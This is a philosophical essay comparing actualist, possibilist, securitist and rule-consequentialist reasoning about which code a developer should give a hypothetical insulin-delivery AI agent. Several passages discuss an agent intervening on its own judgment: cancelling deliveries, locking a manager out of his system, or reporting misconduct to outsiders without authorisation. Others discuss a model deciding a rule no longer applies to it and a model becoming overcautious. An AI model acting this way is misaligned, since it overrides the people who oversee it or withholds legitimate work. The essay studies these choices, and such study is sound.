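The choice of wording could still mislead a regulator. Suppose a company would release its agent with no rule if it didn't install Code A without checks. It can truthfully say that installing Code A is better than not installing it, because Code A is worth 25 points and having no rule is worth 0. But it could have installed Code B, which is worth 54. The regulator should ask which codes the company could install and compare them all.

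### The developer as adviser

A friend should tell Procrastinate to decline, which supports actualism. Goldman's example also supports it. A politically radical friend has been offered a job at a university where the social climate would turn him into a conservative elitist. You might well advise him to turn it down, and Goldman thinks it would be irresponsible to ignore the same weakness in yourself if you received the offer.

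Feldman replies that the best advice is sometimes false, so what the friend should say may differ from what Procrastinate ought to do. But in saying this, Feldman also accepts that the friend should treat Procrastinate's laziness as a fact. A developer is in much the same position as the friend, because its code is a kind of advice to the model and is useful only if it leads to good conduct. If the model would misapply Code A whatever the developer did, Feldman's reasoning would favour Code B. A possibilist can therefore hold both that the model ought to intervene, because it could do so correctly, and that the developer ought to train it not to.

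The comparison with a friend giving advice is imperfect because the friend can only talk, whereas a developer can retrain the model, test it on more documents or delay its release. The developer can treat the model's mistakes as given only if none of this would help.

False advice is also riskier in a code than in a conversation. If the developer tells the model that intervening is always wrong, when the real reason for the rule is that the model isn't reliable enough to intervene, the model may draw wrong conclusions about cases the developer never considered, such as condemning a pharmacist who stops a dangerous delivery. The developer can avoid this by stating the real reason, but a model that overestimates its own reliability could then conclude that the rule no longer applies to it. Tests of compliance would have to cover the explanation as well as the rule.

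### When part of the ideal makes things worse

If a model cannot follow the whole ideal code, installing as much of it as possible can be a mistake. *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), by the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, shows that when one condition of the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the others may no longer be desirable.

Suppose the price of a chemical is 10 − Q dollars a tonne when factories sell Q tonnes a day. Each tonne costs 2 dollars to make and does 4 dollars of damage to a river. Another tonne is therefore worth making only if it is worth at least 6 dollars to buyers, so the best output is 4 tonnes a day. The net benefit to everyone, counting the damage to the river, is 4Q − Q²/2 dollars a day, which is 8 dollars at that output.

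Competing factories that pay for the damage will produce 4 tonnes. If they do not pay, they will expand until the price falls to 2 dollars, when they produce 8 tonnes and the damage cancels the whole benefit. A monopolist holds back output to keep the price up. If it pays nothing for the damage, its profit is (8 − Q)Q, which is highest at 4 tonnes. If it has to pay, its profit is (4 − Q)Q, which is highest at 2 tonnes.

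| Net benefit per day | Factories compete | One factory has a monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| They pay for the damage | 8 | 6 |
| They do not pay | 0 | 8 |

The best arrangement includes both competition and making factories pay. But if nobody can make them pay, breaking up the monopoly reduces the net benefit from 8 dollars to zero.

The insulin example has the same structure. In the best arrangement, the agent reads test reports correctly and acts on them at once, but acting at once does more harm than good if the agent misreads too many of them. So a developer can't assume that every clause it takes from the ideal code is an improvement. A clause requiring the agent to cancel dangerous deliveries may have been best only when combined with one requiring it to reverse mistaken cancellations within the hour, which the wholesaler's software may not allow.

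The theory does not favour simple codes in general. Making factories pay lowers the net benefit under a monopoly but raises it from 0 to 8 under competition. A developer has to estimate how the clauses will work together in its own model.

Possibilists can accept all of this, because Lipsey and Lancaster were writing about conditions that cannot be met. Actualists go further and apply the same reasoning to conditions that an agent could meet but won't.

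### Reasons given in published codes

Some developers have justified parts of their codes in a similar way, although the comparison with actualism is an inference. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight. Anthropic explains that training is still far from perfect, so a version of the model could have mistaken values without knowing it, and people need to be able to find and correct them. It says it would not need to single out safety if it were confident that the model would escape human control only when doing so was truly right. Anthropic has therefore chosen a rule for a model it cannot fully trust, and accepts that a different rule might suit a more trustworthy one.

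The constitution's passage on whistleblowing is even closer to the choice between Codes A and B. Anthropic accepts that it could in principle be right for the model to report severe misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, once it had exhausted other options. But Anthropic tells the model to rule this out for now, because the model's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes would be serious, and society has no established ways of handling such reports. It acknowledges that this may differ from what an exemplary professional would do. Some of these reasons concern the model's compliance, while the last concerns how other people would respond.

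OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, lists execution errors among the risks that its rules address. The model may understand a task and still get it wrong, for instance by giving an incorrect dose of a medicine. OpenAI addresses this risk partly by having the model limit side effects, express uncertainty and give users the information they need to decide for themselves. These provisions would be less useful if the model never made mistakes.

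This reasoning supports a realistic code, but a possibilist could accept nearly all of it, since the model's mistakes and society's missing institutions are not the developer's own choices. Commercial pressure is harder to classify. Anthropic writes that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that competition and limited time and resources shape its own efforts. Anthropic does not control its rivals' conduct, but it partly chooses how quickly to release a model in response, and treating that choice as fixed would be fully actualist reasoning. Anthropic also says that it takes full responsibility for its actions despite these conditions.

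### Bad character as an excuse

*How to Be an Actualist and Blame People* (Timmerman and Swenson, 2019) illustrates the complaint that actualists let people off too easily with the case of Gabi, who has 500 dollars. If she keeps the money until tomorrow, she will be able to save three lives, but she would buy a tablet computer instead. Knowing this, she buys the tablet today to avoid doing wrong tomorrow. For an actualist, buying it today is permissible because keeping the money would save nobody, but buying it tomorrow would be wrong because by then she could save the three people by choosing to.

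The objection is more serious when the agent does harm now to prevent herself from doing more harm later. In another of their cases, Tammy has caught a stray cat. If she lets it go, she will catch it again later and torture it for ten minutes. If she tortures it for five minutes now, she will leave it alone afterwards. She could release it and never hurt it, but she wouldn't. Actualists seem to have to say that she ought to torture the cat for five minutes.

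Goldman discusses a version with human victims. Smith is robbing a pawnshop when a family of six walks in. Unless he murders the owner at once, she will call for help, the family will respond, and Smith will kill all six. Goldman accepts that he ought to kill the owner if these are the facts. Goldman suggests that people who disagree may be thinking of what Smith should do on his evidence, since he would be weighing a certain murder against murders that are only probable. She adds that actualists can avoid the verdict by holding that a murder now is infinitely worse than one later, though she concedes that this theory of value may seem artificial.

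Her best reply is that few people would object if Smith knocked the owner unconscious to stop himself from killing the family, so preventing one's own later wrongs must have some moral weight. This is right, but it does not show that the weight is enough to justify murder. Someone could accept that Smith may knock the owner out and still hold that Smith may not kill one person to protect others from himself.

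Goldman argues that actualists demand more of people whose character is merely weak than critics allow. People can often change their character over time, and actualists will say that they ought to if it would lead them to act better. Until then, they should plan around their faults. Doing the best thing available does not remove those faults. Suppose a lecturer takes books home instead of her students' papers because she would never finish grading them. She still has the defect, as shown by what she would do if she took the papers home.

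Goldman also considers a lecturer who would fail to grade the papers only because she has already decided not to. It would be absurd for her to cite that decision as her reason for taking the books. Goldman solves this by counting decisions among the things a person can do now. If resolving to grade the papers would lead her to grade them, she ought to resolve to do so and take the papers home.

Timmerman and Swenson discuss blame, starting from the plausible principle that a person is blameless if her act is permissible on her evidence and she does it for the right reasons and none of the wrong ones. Combined with actualism, this principle seems to make both Gabi and Tammy blameless. One way to avoid this result is to adopt Jackson and Pargetter's version of actualism, on which Tammy also ought not to torture the cat at all, and violates that obligation. But she then has two conflicting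 obligations, and the theory does not determine which one she should act on.

Their other solution is to trace blame to earlier choices. If Daisy takes a drug on Friday to make herself forget a promise, many people would blame her for breaking it on Saturday, even though she no longer knows she made it. Similarly, if years of selfish choices made Gabi the kind of person who would buy the tablet, she can be to blame for buying it today. Timmerman and Swenson accept that she is blameless if she had no part in forming her character, though they admit that this is still somewhat counterintuitive.

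### A company that pleads its own carelessness

Suppose the insulin agent's developer tells its customers, "We are installing Code B because we know we would neglect the checks that Code A needs." An actualist should first ask why the developer would neglect them. If the directors have already decided to cut the budget, they are like the lecturer who has decided not to grade. They ought to reverse the decision, and if that would keep the checks going, Code A becomes the better choice.

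If a new decision would not last, the company may still be able to change its future conduct in other ways, such as by signing a contract with an outside auditor to carry out the checks every week. Code A would then be worth 75 points per case minus the cost of the contract, so the contract is worth signing if it costs less than 21 points per case. If it does, an actualist would say that the company ought to sign it.

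A simple possibilist could not recommend a contract that costs anything, because the best course open to the company is to install Code A and keep checking without paying an auditor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with Apathetic Andy, who will give to charity tomorrow only if he reads Peter Singer's philosophy tonight. Possibilists permit him to play video games tonight because he could still give tomorrow, while actualists require him to read. The charge of being too easy on bad character therefore applies to both views.

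Now suppose that nothing would make the company keep checking. Actualists would have it install Code B, which seems right because the patients are better off. Whether the company is also blameless depends on its history. If it lost its safety staff because managers ignored their reports for years, the neglect results from the managers' choices, and the company can be to blame for supplying a weaker code than it could have. A new firm that has just inherited a badly run product has a much better excuse.

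The company might also choose Code B for a bad reason and find an excuse later. Timmerman and Swenson imagine John, who is too lazy to swim out to a drowning child. If he had tried, he would have remembered an appointment and turned back, but he doesn't know this. Actualists can still blame him for not trying, since he believed he could save the child. Similarly, a company that rejected Code A to save money, while believing it would keep up the checks, cannot escape blame by showing later that it would have dropped them.

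A company could face a choice like Tammy's, in which it does harm now to prevent itself from doing worse harm later. It could release its agent this month after light testing, causing ten wrongful cancellations of insulin, or wait until June, test the agent properly and cause only one. But if it waited, it would lose patience and release the agent untested, causing forty. On a simple actualist calculation, the company should release the agent now. Goldman replies that the company must first look for anything it can do today that would change what happens in June, such as giving an outside body a veto over the release. If it could do so, releasing the agent this month would be wrong. If it could not, ten cancellations would be better than forty, but the patients affected would have good reason to reject the claim that the company was protecting them.

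## Counting only what the developer can make sure of now

Securitists count as a person's options only the courses of action she can make sure of by what she decides now. Unlike possibilists, they give a company no credit for checks it could carry out next year but won't. They also don't let it treat its own present intentions as facts to work around, which simple actualists allow. Portmore named the view in a 2011 book, but the central idea is Goldman's. She revised her theory in 1978, two years after first defending actualism, because of a problem about what people are able to do.

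### Two senses of "can"

In one sense, Professor Procrastinate can review the student's paper. She can agree today, she will be able to read it once she has agreed, and she will be able to comment once she has read it. On Goldman's first account, a person can do a later act whenever a chain like this leads to it, with each step making the next possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this Ability 1.

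Ability 2 is stricter. A person has it only if she would do the later act were she to want now to do it. If no resolution Procrastinate could make today would lead her to read the paper next week, she lacks Ability 2, even though she will be free to read it then. Goldman came to think that moral principles should assess only what people can do in this stricter sense, because people "could not make practical use of" instructions to do anything else.

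The insulin agent's developer has Ability 1 to keep up its weekly checks because it can run one this week and will be able to run another each week after that. It has Ability 2 only if a decision it made today would still keep the checks going next year.

### The driver in the tunnel

Goldman's main example concerns a single moment. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow lorry. Changing lanes is illegal and would disrupt the traffic, but she is going to do it anyway. She will cause less disruption if she accelerates as she changes lanes. If she accelerates without changing lanes, she will hit the lorry. She is not going to accelerate, whether or not she changes lanes.

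If we take it as given that Jones won't accelerate, she should stay in her lane, and if we take it as given that she will change lanes, she should accelerate. But if she did both, she would drive into the back of the lorry, the worst of the four possible outcomes. Goldman concluded that when we ask what someone ought to do at a given moment, we should not treat what she is freely doing at that moment as a fixed fact. Jones has four complete options, and the best is to stay in her lane without accelerating.

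A company can face the same problem. Suppose the developer's directors meet today to choose a code and decide whether to sign a contract for outside inspection. Signing subtracts 10 points per case but guarantees that the weekly checks will continue. Without the contract, they will lapse. As things stand, the directors are going to install Code A (intervene) and not sign the contract.

| | Sign the contract | Don't sign |
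|---|---|---|
| Code A | 65 | 25 |
| Code B | 48 | 54 |

Given that the directors won't sign the contract, they should install Code B (refuse and report), which is worth 54 points against 25 for Code A. Given that they will install Code A, they should sign, which is worth 65 points against 25 for not signing. If they followed both pieces of advice, they would install Code B and sign the contract, giving up 10 points for checks that add only 4. Securitists avoid this by comparing all four packages, and they recommend Code A with the contract.

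Applying Goldman's earlier theory only to decisions would not rescue it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Suppose that in deciding to agree to the student's request, Procrastinate would be deciding to make a false promise. It may still be true that if she decided to agree *and comment*, she would do both. Someone who considers only the decision to agree will tell her to decline, and will overlook the fuller decision that leads to the best result. Directors can make the same mistake when they ask what would happen if they chose Code A, by picturing themselves choosing it without a budget for the checks. They should also ask what would happen if they approved the code, the contract and the budget in one vote.

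### How far securitists and actualists disagree

Actualists can accept much of this. In *Portmore on Possibilism* (2009), a blog post, Richard Chappell discusses Portmore's example of Angry Tony, who will beat his son later unless he vents his anger now by slapping a woman, Valerie. Portmore finds it absurd to say that Tony ought to slap Valerie when he could refrain from hitting anyone. Chappell answers that Tony cannot yet choose to hit nobody, because he can choose now whether to slap Valerie but will choose only later whether to beat his son. Chappell accuses possibilists of confusing what Tony will control at some point with what he controls when he has to decide.

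Portmore replied in the comments by adding to the case. Suppose Tony could resolve now to reform, and would succeed if he did, but won't make the resolution. It is still true that he will beat his son if he doesn't slap Valerie. Chappell agrees, but denies that an actualist has to recommend the slap. Tony's present options include making the resolution and hitting nobody, so he ought to do that, even though he won't.

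Chappell's actualism is therefore very close to securitism. Philosophers disagree about whether securitism is itself a form of actualism or of possibilism. Vessel (2015), in *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought*, classes it as actualism, but reports Portmore's suggestion that it is a kind of possibilism with a new account of which courses of action are available. Portmore, in *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, calls his own theory "rationalist possibilism".

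The case of the lapsing checks shows the differences more clearly. Possibilists compare the two codes with the checks in place (75 and 58), and simple actualists compare them without the checks (25 and 54). Securitists first ask what would keep the checks going.

| What would keep the checks going | Possibilists | Simple actualists | Securitists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the company can do today | Code A with checks (75) | Code B (54) | Code B (54) |
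| A firm decision today, which it won't make | Code A with checks (75) | Code B (54) | Code A with that decision (75) |
| Only a contract costing 10, which it won't sign | Code A with checks but no contract (75) | Code B (54) | Code A with the contract (65) |

In the first row, the company could achieve the possibilists' 75, but it would get 25 if it took their advice. In the other two rows, the simple actualists recommend a worse code than necessary because they treat a decision the directors could make today as outside the directors' control.

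### What counts as making sure

Goldman defined ability by what a person would do if she *wanted* to. Some philosophers object that people have no direct control over their wants. Portmore's definition refers to intentions and to background attitudes, such as beliefs and desires. Roughly, a course of action is "scrupulously securable" for someone if she would carry it out given a certain intention and certain background attitudes now. She must also be capable of having that intention and those attitudes, and it must be true that she would have them if she responded properly to her reasons.

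The intention does not have to cover every step. A student may be able to make sure today that she will earn a PhD, even though she can't yet intend to write about ideas she hasn't studied. Similarly, a company can ensure that a model it hasn't built yet will be checked, even if it doesn't know how, provided that funding an inspection body now would lead to those checks.

Requiring agents to respond properly to reasons excludes some methods that would work. Suppose that at two o'clock Doug can make sure he eats a healthy meal at six only by irrationally believing that his life depends on it. Since he has no duty to believe this, Portmore holds that he has no duty at two o'clock to eat the healthy meal at six. Similarly, the directors' checks would not be securable in Portmore's sense if the directors could keep them going only by convincing themselves, against the evidence, that missing one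 would be fatal. A developer that cares only about results might wonder why it should rule out a delusion that would protect patients, though directors who can talk themselves into one false belief can probably talk themselves into others.

Companies can rarely make anything certain. Portmore allows for this by discussing *prospects*, which are probability distributions over possible outcomes. If a gambler passes up his turn to throw the dice, there may be no fact about what he would have rolled, but his throw would still have had a prospect, and so does a contract. Suppose the inspection contract subtracts 10 points per case whether or not it works, and keeps the checks going with probability r. Code A with the contract then averages 15 + 50r points per case, which is more than Code B's 54 only if r is above 0.78. A contract that the company could cancel at a month's notice might not be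 that reliable.

A public promise to keep checking costs less than a contract, but it may achieve little if the company can rewrite its own policy. Suppose a promise costs nothing and raises the chance that the checks continue from zero to 50 per cent. Code A would then be worth 50 and Code B 56, so the company should still install Code B. If the promise raised the chance to 80 per cent, Code A would be worth more, at 65 against about 57 for Code B. How much a promise helps depends largely on the consequences of breaking it. A future finance director would have a reason to keep paying for the checks if customers could cancel their orders without penalty when the checks stopped, but she might not keep paying if the only consequence were some embarrassment when the policy was next revised.

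### Easier duties for worse companies

Vessel objects that securitism makes morality radically more demanding for virtuous people than for vicious ones. Suppose two companies sell the same insulin agent and neither can find an outside inspector. The first would keep up its checks if it decided to, but the second would not. Securitists require the first company to install Code A and pay for years of checks, but require only Code B of the second. The second company therefore spends less because its managers are careless. Cohen and Timmerman add that the difference need not reflect how hard the task is. Each check might be easy for the careless company to run when it falls due.

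Vessel also objects that securitists fail to recognise vice in a wide range of cases. Securitism implies that the careless company does exactly what it ought to do when it installs Code B. Vessel thinks a possibilist variant of Portmore's view would avoid both problems.

These are good objections to the careless company's claim that it has done all that morality requires, but not good reasons for it to install Code A, which would leave its patients worse off. A securitist can also give the actualist's replies about reforming one's character and tracing blame to earlier choices.

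The company might also owe its customers something even if it chose the right code. Portmore argued that Tony surely owes Valerie restitution if he slaps her, and that it is unclear why he would if slapping her is what he ought to do. In *Portmore on Possibilism*, Chappell replies with a version in which Tony will be under a compulsion to beat his son unless he slaps Valerie now. Even possibilists would then say he should slap her, and he would still owe her restitution. So a duty to make amends does not show that the act was wrong. By the same reasoning, a company that rightly installs Code B because it cannot maintain its checks could owe its customers a lower price, or at least a warning that the agent will respond more slowly to dangerous deliveries.

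### Plans that are bound to change

Jacob Ross raised a different problem, which Cohen and Timmerman illustrate with a new version of Alice's wedding invitation. If Alice goes to the wedding, she will get drunk, which is worth −20. If she declines, she could spend the evening on research, worth 15, but she would play video games instead, worth 5, whatever she decides today. The best plan she can secure today is to decline and play video games, so securitists seem to say that, as of today, she ought to play video games that evening. But when she gets home, she will be able to do the research, and securitists will say that she ought to do that. Her obligation will have reversed, although she has done nothing wrong in the meantime.

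The developer faces the same reversal if it cannot secure its checks. The best plan it can secure is to install Code B and let the checks lapse, which is worth 54. But next November it will be able to run that week's check, and it ought to if the burden is less than 4 points per case. So it seems the developer ought now to plan a lapse that it will be wrong to allow then.

Cohen and Timmerman think this is a serious defect. They argue that a fully rational person cannot decide to do something if she knows that, whatever happens, she will later have decisive reason not to do it. Securitists who require her to make that decision are therefore requiring something impossible. Ross designed his version of securitism to avoid such reversals, but Cohen and Timmerman argue that it has the same problem.

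A securitist could instead require only the first part of the plan, which is to install Code B, and treat the lapse in checks as a forecast. Cohen and Timmerman consider and reject a reply of this kind, because the value of the first part still depends on what follows. Their rejection seems too quick, since people can rely on a forecast without being obliged to make it come true. A company that installs Code B because it expects to neglect its checks need not schedule the neglect. Budgeting for checks to end in November would be foolish, because the company might otherwise keep them up.

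### Separating what is right from what to do

Timmerman and Cohen's own proposal, *single obligation hybridism*, uses two kinds of "ought". A person's moral obligation is possibilist: she must carry out the best series of acts she can perform over time. What she has most practical reason to do now depends on what is under her present control. If she can't now make sure of the best series, she practically ought to choose the least bad course she can make sure of. In the original wedding case, Alice acts morally wrongly by declining the invitation, but she practically ought to decline.

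On this view, a company that cannot keep its checks going ought, practically, to install Code B, but it still does wrong by failing to supply Code A with checks. Many customers would probably see it this way, preferring the safer product but still feeling that the company had let them down. In all three cases in the table above, the hybrid view leads to the same code as securitism and differs only in how it judges the company.

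That judgment becomes strange when the company can sign the inspection contract. The company's moral obligation is the possibilist one, so it does not include paying for a contract that the company could do without. Signing would then be sensible but wrong, because it uses up 10 points that a more disciplined company would save. Cohen and Timmerman accept that people sometimes have most reason to do something wrong to avoid doing something worse. But most people would praise a company that recognised its own weakness and paid for a remedy. Hybridists could answer that the weakness deserves the criticism, but under their theory, signing the contract is still wrong.

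### Whose conduct is fixed

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a core intuition behind securitism is that we should treat the parts of our own future that we can't secure as we treat other people's futures. This helps with a difficulty for possibilists, whose advice about the insulin agent depended on whether "the developer" meant the company or its head of training. In both cases, securitists ask what the person or body making the choice could bring about today. The answers may still differ, because a board can sign an inspection contract and a head of training perhaps can't. But this is a difference in their powers, which anyone can check in the company's rules on who may sign what.

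Future directors are different people, even if the company stays the same. Today's directors cannot decide for their successors, but they can leave them a long contract or an inspector their successors cannot dismiss. So today's directors may have to accept that their successors will care less about safety, but they should not assume that those successors will be free to act accordingly.

A company's control over its present staff is also incomplete. Portmore gives the example of a submarine's commanding officer, who can launch a missile by turning his key only if the executive officer turns another key at the same time. The directors can order a weekly check, but the check is useful only if an engineer reads the agent's records. Unlike the commander, the directors have time to respond to a colleague who won't cooperate. Before treating an engineer's neglect as fixed, they should find out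 whether she has too much other work, and whether her manager rewards her for finding mistakes or for finishing quickly.

The company mostly can't control pharmacies, customers or rival developers, but it should still ask what it could change. For example, it can't decide how a pharmacist will react to an automated warning, but it could phone some pharmacies before choosing a code and agree with them on how it will send warnings.

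The model's acts are harder to classify. In some ways they resemble the developer's own later acts, since the developer gave the model its dispositions and can retrain or withdraw it. But Portmore's Two Drugs case illustrates a kind of control that the developer lacks over them. Dr Singh can cure a patient's painful condition by injecting drug A with her right hand and drug B with her left. Either drug alone would kill him, and if she injects neither, he will be in pain for the rest of his life. He has jilted her, and she is going to kill him by injecting only A. She cannot use the fact that she won't inject B to argue that she ought to withhold A. If she responded properly to her reasons for curing him, she would inject both. Portmore concludes that we should not treat an act as fixed if the agent now has the same control over it as over the act we are assessing.

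A developer does not have this kind of control over a model in use. If the directors grasped how much was at stake for the patients, the model would still read that afternoon's test reports exactly as before. The developer also can't simply choose later that the model reads a report correctly, in the way that Procrastinate can later choose to open the paper. (If an employee has to approve each intervention, the company does get a later choice, but only about whether to accept the model's reading.) Possibilists and securitists should therefore both treat a deployed model's mistakes more like another person's acts than like the developer's own.

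But comparing the model with another person can excuse the developer too much, because a developer has more power over its model's character than most people have over anyone else's. Suppose another round of training would raise the model's success rate, p, from 0.7 to 0.85 without any weekly checks. Before counting the cost of the training, Code A would then be worth 62.5 and Code B 57. The company can already get 54 from Code B, so the training is worth doing if it costs less than 62.5 − 54 = 8.5 points per case. A developer that could start this training today should not treat p as fixed at 0.7.

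## Brandt's reformer and the acceptance rate at which a code is judged

If more training would make the insulin agent more reliable, its developer has to choose both a code and how much to train the model to follow it. Parents and teachers similarly choose whether to teach a simple morality or a demanding one, and whether to teach it gently to most children or forcefully to nearly all of them. Rule consequentialists disagree about what acceptance rate to assume when they compare codes, and for the insulin agent that assumption can determine which code ranks best. Much of their debate builds on the work of Richard Brandt, who insisted on counting the burden of teaching a code.

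### What Brandt counted

In one of Brandt's formulations, an act is right if the moral code that would be best for the agent's society permits it. His way of finding that code changed. In 1959, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he judged rules by the consequences of people complying with them, but from 1963 onwards he also counted the effort of teaching a code and the burden on those who learn it. Later he gave weight to the assurance and incentives that come from living among others who accept the same rules.

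In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), in a passage that Adrian Piper quotes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Brandt says that a perfectly benevolent and rational person would support the moral system that maximises the expected happiness of all sentient creatures. The system's burdens include restrictions on freedom, "the unpleasant pangs of guilt" and the effort of moral education. Guilt continues long after the teaching has ended, since a strict code makes people feel bad whenever they fall short. Nobody knows whether AI models feel anything like guilt, but a strict code could have a lasting drawback for them too. A model that has become overcautious about harmful deliveries may delay many harmless ones.

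Piper objects, in the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, that this argument depends entirely on benevolence. Brandt wanted to show that the choice was rational, and he counted desires as rational if they survive "cognitive psychotherapy", roughly a repeated and vivid confrontation with the relevant facts. But if the chooser picks the code because she already cares about everyone's happiness, her choice gives someone who doesn't care no reason to adopt it. A developer that has accepted its patients' welfare as a goal can ignore this objection, but one that cares only about its profits would need some other reason to adopt Brandt's code.

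Brandt also described a way of choosing codes that doesn't require the choosers to be perfectly benevolent. They know all the facts about how each code would affect everyone, have the usual mixture of selfish and unselfish concerns, and have roughly equal bargaining power. Equal power would matter a great deal in the insulin case, because patients who could veto the code would be unlikely to accept one that exposed them to more mistakes so that the developer could save on training.

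### Where a reformer starts

A reformer who proposes a better code has to get people to give up the one they already have. *The Utilitarian Ethics of R. B. Brandt* (1993), a review of his collected essays, reads Brandt as counting the burden of maintaining a code against it, and apparently the burden of establishing it too, because he discusses moral teachers who must start from society's current situation. If that reading is right, the best code for a society depends partly on its current habits.

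This creates a problem for reformers, though this way of stating it is inferred from Brandt's theory. If a reformer counts the difficulty of getting people to give up old rules, the worst rules may survive only because people cling to them, but if she ignores it, she may campaign for a code that hardly any living adult will adopt.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends leaving out the difficulty of getting people to give up moral beliefs they already hold. Suppose a society has brought people up to believe that women should be subservient to men. That belief can't be justified, so the difficulty of getting people to abandon it shouldn't count against a non-sexist code. Counting it would also make the right code vary from place to place. A non-racist code would have been much harder to establish in Mississippi in the 1960s than in Michigan, but rule consequentialists want to endorse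 the same code for both. The article therefore has them imagine teaching each code to children who have no moral code yet, who care mostly about themselves and a few others, and who find each extra rule an effort to learn.

Some rule consequentialists accept that codes may vary. Jenkins (2014), in *On Good People*, argues that different codes for different societies could make some people better off and nobody worse off. That is plausible for customs about gifts or queues, but less so for the racist code, which harms some of the people who live under it.

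The imaginary children help in working out which acts are wrong, because a segregationist's stubbornness does not make segregation any less wrong, but they are a bad device for deciding what to do next. A developer choosing a code is making that second kind of decision, so it should weigh the burden of moving from its present model to the new one. It should also work out which code would be best without that burden, or it could keep an inferior code for years and forget that it was inferior.

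An AI model is also unlike the children. It has absorbed a great deal of human moral discussion before anyone trains a particular code into it, and its customers may have organised their work around an earlier version. Either factor can make a new code harder or easier to install.

### A fixed rate of 90 per cent

Brandt and Hooker both judge codes by what would happen if 90 per cent of people accepted them, which for Hooker means 90 per cent of each new generation. If V(p) is the value of a code at acceptance rate p, and C(p) is the cost of installing it to that level, the best code is the one with the highest

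V(0.9) − C(0.9)

Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, describe 90 per cent acceptance as a compromise, close enough to 100 per cent to preserve the idea that moral rules are for everybody but low enough to make people plan for those who won't cooperate. They also exclude future generations if genetic engineering or some other breakthrough has changed their nature. AI models are further from human nature than those generations would be, so Hooker's test was not meant for them.

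Michael Ridge, who proposed a rival version, objects that the number is arbitrary and could as easily be 88 or 92 per cent. Hooker and Fletcher answer that the arbitrariness matters very little if the resulting rules have no implausible implications. Their answer is reasonable as long as nearby rates lead to the same rules, but they don't always.

Ridge also objects that a code designed for 90 per cent acceptance may be a bad guide when acceptance is much lower. If nearly everyone already accepts good rules, preaching them is arrogant, so the code will forbid it. In a society where only 60 per cent accept them, preaching might be a duty. Hooker and Fletcher reply that Hooker's code also contains a general rule to do good for others, up to some limit of self-sacrifice, and that this rule would require people to preach where it helped. This reply creates a problem for a developer, because telling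 an agent to do good wherever it sees the chance gives it back the wide discretion that makes Code A (intervene) dangerous.

### The average over every rate

Ridge's own proposal is to do without a special rate. An act is right if it is permitted by a code whose average expected value, across all levels of acceptance from 0 to 100 per cent, is at least as high as that of any other code. In the same symbols, the best code has the highest

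average of V(p) − C(p), for p from 0 to 1

Ridge's averaging across acceptance rates removes the need to defend 90 per cent against 91. Hooker and Fletcher point out that it also lets one extreme value determine which code is chosen. Suppose a steady code is worth 100 whether 1 per cent, 50 per cent or 100 per cent of people accept it, while an erratic code is worth −10 at the two lower rates and 323 at 100 per cent. The steady code averages 100 and the erratic one 101, so Ridge has to prefer the erratic code, although it is much worse at two of the three rates. This is especially odd if no society could reach 100 per cent. Ridge could leave out unattainable rates, or give them less weight, but a single extreme value at an attainable rate could still determine the choice.

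They also complain about the work involved. Comparing three codes at every whole-percentage acceptance rate from 0 to 100 means solving 303 problems, and using tenths of a per cent means solving about 3,000. A software company could easily do the arithmetic, but it would have trouble getting the evidence, since nobody would build a model that followed its code a third of the time just to see how much harm it did.

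### The rate at which a code does best

Smith, in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, asks why anyone would average over all the rates when a society will only ever have one of them. (She is the philosopher who, as Holly Goldman, defended actualism in 1976.) She imagines one generation choosing what to teach the next. The teachers can influence how many people accept a code, for example by using harsher methods, so they are choosing a rate as well as a code. They should therefore look for the rate at which each code does the most good, compare the codes at those rates, and teach the winner up to its own best rate. The best code is the one with the highest

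maximum of V(p) − C(p), for p from 0 to 1

Smith expects this peak to fall below 100 per cent for most codes. People resist rules that ask a lot of them, and at some point winning over the remaining resisters takes more effort than their cooperation is worth. In her illustration, Code E does more good than Code F if everyone accepts the code. But Code F does best at about 75 per cent acceptance, where it does more good than Code E does at any level of acceptance. A generation that wanted the best results would teach Code F and stop once about 75 per cent of people accepted it.

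She adds that this is not necessarily a reason to ask less of people. A demand they rarely meet may still inspire them to try harder and comply more often than they would without it. Developers could test whether the same is true of models by comparing versions trained with and without an aspiration that neither can fully live up to.

### Three answers for the insulin agent

The developer of the insulin agent can apply all three tests by using p, the share of cases in which the model applies its code as intended, in place of the acceptance rate. This substitution is more reasonable because Smith's graph measures both how many agents accept a code and on how many occasions they accept it. The two still differ, because p measures only conduct, whereas someone who accepts a code in Hooker's sense feels guilty about breaking it, resents others who break it and believes those attitudes are justified.

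Suppose ordinary training gets the model to a p of 0.7, so installing either code up to that point requires no deduction from its value. Above 0.7, the deduction for both codes rises in a straight line to 30 points per case at 0.9, then more steeply to 80 points at 1. As before, Code A is worth 250p − 150 and Code B (refuse and report) is worth 40 + 20p before the deduction.

| p | Installation cost | Code A after cost | Code B after cost |
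|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −150 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −25 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 25 | 54 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 35 | 41 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 45 | 28 |
| 1.0 | 80 | 20 | −20 |

At a fixed rate of 0.9, Code A wins by 45 to 28. Averaged over all rates, Code B wins by 41.5 to −33.5. Code B also wins Smith's test, because its highest score is 54 (at a rate of 0.7), while Code A's is 45 (at 0.9). If installation were free, both codes would score highest at a rate of 1, and Code A would win Smith's test by 100 to 60.

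The fixed-rate result is sensitive to the rate chosen. Code A beats Code B only when p is above about 0.83, so a philosopher who had settled on 80 per cent would have chosen Code B. Neither rate is obviously more reasonable, yet the choice between them determines whether the software may lock a manager out of his own system.

Ridge's test does no better here. Each code's value rises linearly with the acceptance rate, so averaging over all rates gives the same comparison as using a rate of 50 per cent, which is hardly less arbitrary than 90 per cent. Much of Code A's bad score comes from rates near zero, where it repeatedly cancels good deliveries, and no developer would release such a model. Code A scores higher, by about 34 to 29, if the average covers only rates from 70 to 100 per cent, but Code B scores higher again if the range starts at 50 per cent.

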